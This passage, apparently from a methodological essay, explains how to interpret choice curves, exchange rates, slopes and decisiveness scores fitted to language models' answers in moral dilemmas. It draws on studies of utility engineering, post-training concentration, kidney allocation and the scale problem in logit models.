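This probability is one half when the two averages are equal, whatever the variances, so an even split has the same meaning here as in a graded dilemma and depends on the same conditions. For each good X, they fitted a logarithmic curve to the average utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

*Utility Engineering* excluded goods for which the curve fitted poorly. It treated two amounts as worth the same when their fitted utilities were equal, and derived the exchange rate from those amounts. The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, later applied a similar method to newer models.

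Unlike a single choice curve, this method can compare goods that no prompt sets directly against each other, and with many overlapping pairs a researcher can check whether the choices form a consistent ranking. But the exchange rate comes from two fitted curves, so it does not show that GPT-4o split evenly in any actual comparison of ten American lives with one Japanese life. A simple check would be to ask GPT-4o that question directly, varying the numbers in steps.

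The formula also gives a constant rate only in a special case. Setting U_X(N_X) equal to U_Y(N_Y) and solving for the amount of Y gives

N_Y = exp((b_X − b_Y) / a_Y) × N_X^(a_X / a_Y)

The ratio of N_Y to N_X is the same at every amount only if a_X equals a_Y. Suppose a_X is 1, a_Y is 0.8 and b_X exceeds b_Y by 0.5. One unit of X is then worth about 1.9 units of Y, but 100 units of X are worth about 590, or 5.9 each. An exchange rate is therefore incomplete without the amounts at which it applies.

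Large rates can also come from small differences in utility. If utility rises slowly with quantity, at a = 0.3 for both goods, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a utility difference of 0.3 × ln(10), or 0.69. With a variance of 1 for each outcome, the model would choose the favoured good only 69 percent of the time when the numbers on both sides were equal. A change of wording that moved one good's utility by a few tenths would change the rate severalfold. These values of a and the variances are hypothetical, but readers could use the same calculation with a study's own estimates to judge how seriously to take a striking rate.

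The question also differs from a dilemma. Mazeika and colleagues asked which of two observations implied a preferable state of the world, whereas in the promise dilemma, choosing one side means giving up the other. A model could reasonably answer the two kinds of question differently, so their rates need not match.

### A switching point or a stable valuation

On a modest reading, the 50 percent point is the number of people at which the model's answers switch from mostly one option to mostly the other, for one prompt, one readout and one group of settings. This reading holds even if the runs have different thresholds or the two values cannot be ranked. It is often all a developer needs, for instance to predict when an assistant with a fixed prompt will disclose a secret. But it gives no reason to expect the same number in another story.

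The stronger reading is that the model has a stable valuation of promises and injuries, which the dilemma reveals. Mazeika and colleagues provide much of the evidence for a claim like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples contained a preference cycle. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across languages, phrasings and option labels, and also when the question followed long software logs. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

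The rates can be unstable even when the correlation is high. Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them leaves a correlation unchanged, and moderate changes to a few goods hardly reduce it. But an exchange rate depends on the exact differences between the goods' utilities. Buchanan and Foster used three wordings of the same portfolio question to estimate one such rate, the expected return that models give up to avoid risk. The table gives their risk-aversion estimates, corrected for position bias and multiplied by 1,000.

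| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Gemma's rate is stable enough to treat as an indifference rate, at least for this task. Llama's rate falls by a factor of about 60 when the same portfolios appear in a compact table. The standard errors within each wording are small for both models, so testing only one wording would have made Llama's rate look reliable.

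A stable valuation of two goods should also be consistent with how the model compares each of them to a third. Suppose the model splits evenly between sparing eight people a broken arm and giving €5,000 to a hospital. If it values the promise as much as sparing the eight people, it should also split evenly between the promise and the €5,000. This test uses the same amounts throughout, so it does not depend on a constant rate. A model that passes it with several third goods is closer to having a common scale of value than a set of separate switching points.

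The most demanding tests measure behavior other than choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94 percent. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition in which the best entry would lead a sponsor to fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked highly over work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. Work done after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models were capable of doing better.

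This result is evidence against treating fitted utilities as general motives. It is weaker evidence against a stable valuation, since a model could weigh outcomes consistently when choosing between them and still write every essay equally well. A closer test of a claim about promises and injuries would be to give the model a task in which it can disclose the secret, vary the number of people who would benefit, and see whether it starts disclosing at about the same number as in the dilemma.

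## What the slope says about decisiveness

Two models can split evenly at the same stakes and still behave very differently at higher or lower stakes. Suppose a second model also breaks the promise in half of its runs at N = 8, but has a slope of 4.8 per doubling instead of 1.2. At 16 people it breaks the promise in 99 percent of runs, compared with 77 percent for the original model. The slope depends both on how much weight a model gives the stakes and on how much its answers vary for other reasons, so a steeper slope alone doesn't show that the second model is more decisive or that it gives more weight to injuries.

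### Weight divided by noise

Suppose a model breaks the promise whenever this total is above zero:

w × log2(N) − k + σ × e

Here w is the weight of each doubling of N, k is the weight of the promise, e is a random number from the standard logistic distribution, and σ is the size of the noise. Dividing the total by σ doesn't change its sign, so the choice curve is

log-odds of breaking the promise = −k/σ + (w/σ) × log2(N)

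Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, gives this derivation for any number of variables. The fitted slope is w/σ, the weight divided by the noise. The values w = 1.2, k = 3.6 and σ = 1 give the curve in the running example, and so do w = 4.8, k = 14.4 and σ = 4. More runs would not distinguish these two models, because their choice probabilities are equal at every stakes level.

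The 50 percent point is a ratio too, but the noise cancels:

(k/σ) / (w/σ) = k/w

Doubling σ halves the slope to 0.6 but leaves the 50 percent point at N = 8. Researchers can therefore compare 50 percent points when they can't compare slopes, provided the noise favours neither option.

### From 50 to 75 percent

Psychologists often convert a slope into a just-noticeable difference, here the rise in the stakes that takes the choice probability from 50 to 75 percent. At 75 percent the odds are 3 to 1, so the log-odds are ln(3), or 1.10. For the promise dilemma this gives

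ln(3) / 1.2 = 0.92 doublings

or a rise from 8 people to about 15. The matching probit curve gives 0.96 doublings, although its σ of 1.42 looks nothing like a slope of 1.2. The just-noticeable difference is therefore a convenient way to compare fits with different link functions. With 50 runs per level, the 95 percent interval for the slope was 0.99 to 1.46, which corresponds to between 0.75 and 1.11 doublings.

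The term "just-noticeable difference" suits comparisons of physical weights better than dilemmas. A person who can't reliably tell two weights apart has failed to notice a difference, but a model may distinguish 9 people from 8 and still give nearly the same mix of answers. The just-noticeable difference is also the inverse of the slope, that is, noise divided by the weight placed on the number of people, so it doesn't separate noise from weight either.

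### The scale problem in studies of people

Researchers who study human choices call this the scale problem, and it has misled them. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed that leaving a relevant variable out of a choice model shrinks the other coefficients towards zero, even if the missing variable is unrelated to the others. The omission adds noise, which increases σ, and σ divides every coefficient. In ordinary linear regression, the same omission adds noise but doesn't bias the coefficients.

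Cramer (2006) retraces the argument in *Robustness of Logit Analysis* and tests it by simulation. Leaving out one of two equally important variables lowered the other's coefficient from 1.00 to 0.66 on average, but the remaining variable's average effect on the choice probability stayed at 0.129. A flattened curve can therefore correctly describe how often people choose each option while understating how much the variable matters to each person.

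Allison's example concerns the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In separate logistic regressions, each extra article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8 percent and a woman's by about 4 percent, a statistically significant difference. This could mean that universities rewarded men more for the same work, or that unmeasured factors played a larger part in women's careers, which would tend to make all the women's coefficients smaller. Most of their other coefficients were smaller too, and once Allison allowed the noise to differ between the sexes, the difference for articles was no longer significant.

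This correction works only if at least one variable has the same underlying weight in both groups, because the ratio of the noise levels can then be calculated from that variable's coefficients. In the 1990s, the choice modellers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere recommended a related check for consumer surveys, which tests whether multiplying all of one group's coefficients by a single number gives the other group's. If it does, the groups may differ only in how noisy their choices are. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) discusses the argument that many apparent differences in consumers' tastes are actually differences in noise.

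People often switch when asked to choose between the same two gambles again only minutes later, so economists fit choice curves to the difference in value between the gambles. Wilcox (2008) notes in *Stochastically More Risk Averse* that, in these models, a more risk-averse person does not necessarily take the safe option more often.

Suppose a person chooses between £50 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, and the utility of z pounds is z^(1−ρ), where a higher ρ means more aversion to risk. At ρ = 0.5, the certain £50 is better by 2.07 units. At ρ = 0.8, it is better by only 0.93, because the whole utility scale has shrunk. With the same noise, the more cautious person therefore takes the certain money 72 percent of the time and the less cautious one 89 percent. Wilcox's remedy is to divide the difference in utility by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes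 on offer. This gives 0.21 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.37 at ρ = 0.8, so the more cautious person is now more likely to take the certain money, as expected. The same problem could arise in dilemmas. If the noise in a model's answers depends on the range of outcomes in the prompt, two stories can produce different slopes even when an injury has the same weight in both.

### What can make a curve steep

Suppose a model keeps the promise in 95 percent of runs when 7 people would be injured and breaks it in 95 percent when 9 would be. The slope is then about 16 log-odds units per doubling of the number injured. The model may value injuries firmly enough that one more clearly outweighs the remaining noise, but a low sampling temperature would also produce such a curve.

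A third possibility is that the model follows a rule with a cut-off, such as "disclose if at least eight people would be hurt", and doesn't weigh anything near that number. A researcher can test for such a rule by changing how bad the injuries are. Replacing the broken arms with bruises should push the 50 percent point well above 8 if the model weighs harm, but leave it unchanged if the model follows a rule about the number of people.

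In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found behaviour close to such rules when models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer, giving eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the other attributes were. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the patient who drank less often. The 289 people who made the same choices also tended to put age before drinking, but they sometimes preferred an older patient if the younger one both drank frequently and had had cancer.

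Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' pattern to a lexicographic ordering, in which one attribute decides and the others only break ties. Their attributes had only two values each, so a very large weight on age would look the same as an absolute priority for age. A graded version could distinguish the two by narrowing the age gap from 40 years to 20, 10 and 5 and checking whether the other attributes begin to affect the choices.

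### How post-training concentrates the answers

A curve can also be steep because of post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. The model's scores for the two answers were 14.75 apart, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, far above OpenAI's maximum of 2. Yet the model could describe the distribution accurately when asked for it in a single reply.

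To find out where this comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three small models with their base versions, which had no post-training. They measured the average distance between the requested and actual distributions across five tasks, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
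| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were far from perfect, and the post-trained Llama did better than its base on one of the five tasks. But in OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the distance grew with each step of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Further training on text and code without instructions had no such effect on Qwen2.5.

The prompts for the base models included three worked examples and those for the post-trained models included none, which could explain some of the difference. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and adding different proportions of the weight changes from post-training to the base model. In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the likeliest answer rose from 0.59 with none of the changes to 0.85 with 100 percent of them and 0.95 with 125 percent. In OLMo-2, it rose from 0.40 with none to 0.48 with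 100 percent and 0.55 with 125 percent.

Following an instruction to randomize is a different task from choosing between two values, so these results don't show how much post-training steepens a curve in a dilemma. A test by Jang and colleagues is more relevant. They had GPT-4o answer opinion questions in the role of a described person, repeating each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times. For 57 of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

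The promise dilemma would allow a direct test on any model with a public base version. Suppose the base model has an intercept of −0.9 and a slope of 0.3, and the post-trained model has an intercept of −3.6 and a slope of 1.2. Post-training has multiplied both by four, so the 50 percent point is still 8 people, and there is no sign that the relative weight of promises and injuries has changed. If the post-trained intercept were −2.4 instead, the 50 percent point would have fallen to 4 people, and training would have changed that relative weight as well as the concentration.

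Evidence also suggests that concentration is largely a trait of the model, not of the values at issue. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) gave 32 open-weight models dilemmas about self-driving cars that varied along nine dimensions, including the number, age and species of those at risk. They measured confidence as the squared difference between the probabilities of the two options. Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and most Llama models were not. People, by contrast, strongly prefer to save more lives but are much less sure whether a car should swerve or stay on course. A steep curve from a Gemma model is therefore weak evidence that the model has an especially firm view of that dilemma.

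### What can make a curve shallow

A slope of 0.3 per doubling could reflect ambivalence, where the stakes affect the model's answers but strong considerations on both sides keep those answers mixed over a wide range. It could also reflect insensitivity, where the number of people hardly affects the answers. The earlier test, which drops the promise and asks the model to choose between sparing 8 people and sparing 32, helps distinguish the two.

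Pooling wordings with different 50 percent points also flattens a curve, because the wording acts as one of Yatchew and Griliches's missing variables. Suppose every wording has slope b and the 50 percent points vary with a standard deviation of s doublings. Cramer's version of their formula then gives

pooled slope ≈ b / √(1 + b²s² / 3.29)

where 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution.

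| Slope of each wording | Pooled slope, s = 0.5 | Pooled slope, s = 1 | Pooled slope, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| perfect step | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the last column, the pooled slope is between 0.7 and 0.9 whether each wording gives a gentle curve or a perfect step. The slope there measures how much the wordings differ and barely depends on how firmly the model answers any one of them.

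Wording can easily matter this much in models whose answers otherwise barely vary. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, rose by 0.417 nats. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words raised the entropy by 0.003 nats. Researchers often have good reasons to vary the order and phrasing, but they should estimate the slope within each version before combining the results.

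### Variation within and between runs

Token probabilities can show where some of the noise comes from, using the variance identity from the comparison of readouts:

Var(choice) = E[b(1 − b)] + Var(b)

Here b is again the probability of "break" at the answer token. The first term is the variation within runs, and the second is the variation between runs. Three models that all break the promise in half of their runs at N = 8 can differ completely in how much of their variation comes from each term.

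| Probability of "break" just before the answer | Variance within runs | Variance between runs | Between-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every run | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 in half of the runs, 0.9 in the other half | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 0 in half of the runs, 1 in the other half | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment is close to the first row. The average variance in GPT-4o's choices was 0.1109. Only 0.0046 of that, or about 4 percent, was between runs, probably because so little text came before the brand name. The other 96 percent came from sampling the name itself.

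The effect of that text is easy to overestimate when replies at all 16 prices are combined. At a fixed price, the typical spread in the token probability was only about 0.07. Across all prices, 89 percent of the replies that began "I would choose to buy" and went straight on to a brand in bold named Pampers, compared with 58 percent of those that began "I would choose" and went straight on to a brand. But the model may simply have used the longer phrase more often when Pampers was cheap.

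A large between-run share would mean that the model had often more or less settled its answer before it reached the answer token, and had settled it differently in different runs. A shallow curve would then be a mixture of decisive runs, as in the earlier case where the threshold differed in every run. If b is 0.5 in every run, the text leaves both answers equally likely, which could happen whether the model weighed both sides carefully or ignored the question.

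The share doesn't show why the runs diverged. An early sentence about the injured people might supply a reason for breaking the promise, or a chance choice of words might push the answer one way for no good reason. The researcher could sort the runs by the considerations they mention and check whether these predict b. The researcher could also replace the reasoning with a paraphrase and check whether b stays the same.

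With an open-weight model, a researcher can estimate the split even without token probabilities by stopping each run just before the answer and drawing two answers from the same text. The covariance between the paired answers across runs equals Var(b), because the two answers share only that text. With models that hide their reasoning and don't let users continue from a fixed text, neither method works, and the researcher can measure only the total variance.

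### Indecision in people and in models

The kidney study is the clearest comparison of models with people on this subject. In its main experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model answered the series 60 times at a temperature of 1. Among people, 17.3 percent of choices went against the majority for that pair. Among the models, the figure ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

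The human percentage comes from many people, while the model percentage comes from one chooser answering repeatedly. Much of the human figure must therefore reflect disagreement between people. Pooling people flattens a choice curve just as pooling wordings does, so a crowd of individuals who never hesitate could produce 17 percent. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital or company would query a single system many times, so what matters is whether its answers reflect the range of human judgment. That is a good reason to worry about deploying such a system, but it doesn't show that a typical person is less decisive than a model.

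Repeated answers from the same person are a fairer comparison. People who face the same kidney choice in several sessions change their answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time. A chooser who goes against their usual answer with probability p gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is at most 12 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is within the human range, and at most 0.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed and people had days between sessions. It still suggests that most of these 2024 and 2025 models were more consistent than individual people, though by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

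Dickerson and colleagues also let models and people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used this option fairly evenly across the pairs, but models rarely used it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku again the main exception. Replacing the coin with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

This is better evidence of a real difference, because a single answer can express indecision, so pooling doesn't create it. But choosing a coin flip doesn't necessarily mean that the two sides are evenly balanced. Hosseini suggests in a Penn State news article (Fetzer, *Who gets the kidney?*, 2026) that people may choose the coin because they don't want to accept agency for the result. A model that never chooses the coin may lack that reluctance, even if it weighs the two sides almost equally.

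Training can make models flip a coin more often without teaching them when a flip is appropriate. Four open-weight models began to flip coins after Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,960 human decisions. More than 60 percent of those flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models failed to flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Decisiveness scores

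Some researchers summarize decisiveness across a whole set of preferences in one number. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) uses such a score to measure the side effects of training models on invented documents, a common way to give a model a chosen belief or habit. The paper compares training the finished assistant directly with "grafting", which means training the base model and then adding the resulting weight changes to the assistant.

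For each version, they collected choices between pairs from a set of 500 items and fitted a Thurstone model, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The decisiveness score is the average of

|2P − 1|

over pairs of items, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. It is 0 if every pair is an even split and 100, after multiplying by 100, if every choice is certain.

| Model | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
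|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

For Qwen3-14B, direct training lowered the average probability of the preferred item from 0.83 to 0.67. Nutter and colleagues interpret such a fall as a loss of coherent preferences. That is plausible, but the score, like a slope, can fall either because choices become noisier or because preferences between the items become weaker. A stronger position bias would also lower it by producing more even splits. Comparing the fitted utilities before and after training would help a little. If their differences had all shrunk by the same factor, the relative preferences would have survived, but the comparison could not distinguish more noise from uniformly weaker preferences.

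The score also depends on the items. For the same model and curve in the promise dilemma, averaging |2P − 1| over all seven stakes levels gives 66. Leaving out N = 1 and N = 64 gives 55, and using only 4, 8 and 16 people gives 36. Nutter and colleagues use one set of items throughout, so their comparisons within each model are sound, but comparing their scores with those from a study of closer choices would be meaningless.

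Jang and colleagues found that post-training concentrates answers, and Nutter and colleagues found that later training on documents can spread them out again. Neither kind of training targeted how strongly the model holds its preferences in general, so it is risky to treat a high score or a steep curve as a sign of conviction.

### Which slopes can be compared

Slopes are safe to compare if the model, prompt format, temperature and stakes scale are the same. Suppose the promise dilemma has a slope of 1.2 with broken arms and 0.6 with sprained wrists, both with one-word answers at a temperature of 1. The sampler adds the same noise in both cases, so the gap between the token scores must grow half as fast for sprains. With 50 runs per level, each slope has a standard error of about 0.12, so a difference of less than about 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

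If the model reasons before it answers, the comparison is less reliable, because its reasoning about sprains may vary more from run to run. Where token probabilities are available, the variance between runs can show this. Helzner also limits claims about choice sensitivity to comparisons within one experimental design, because choices give only the product of sensitivity and differences in utility.

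Other comparisons of slope mix the weight of the stakes with something else.

| Slopes compared | What else may cause the difference |
|---|---|
| Two models at the same temperature | Training sets the size of each model's score gaps |
| A base model and its post-trained version | Post-training concentrates the answers |
| One-word answers and answers after reasoning | Text before the answer varies between runs |
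| One wording and several pooled wordings | Pooling flattens the curve |
| A doubling scale and a raw scale | The slopes are in different units |
| One model and a group of people | People differ from one another |

To compare how two models weigh the stakes, a researcher can vary a second feature of the dilemma and take the ratio of the two slopes within each model. Suppose one model has a slope of 1.2 per doubling of the number of people and 0.6 per doubling of the weeks each arm takes to heal, while another has slopes of 4.8 and 1.2. The second model is steeper on both, perhaps only because its training concentrated its answers more. But its ratio is 4 and the first model's is 2, so it gives the number of people twice as much weight relative to healing time. Noise cancels from these ratios, as it does from the 50 percent point, as long as each model's answers are equally noisy in both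 sets of runs. Allison points out that unequal noise can shrink or stretch a coefficient but can't reverse its sign, so it can't explain why one model becomes more willing to break the promise as the stakes rise and another becomes less willing.
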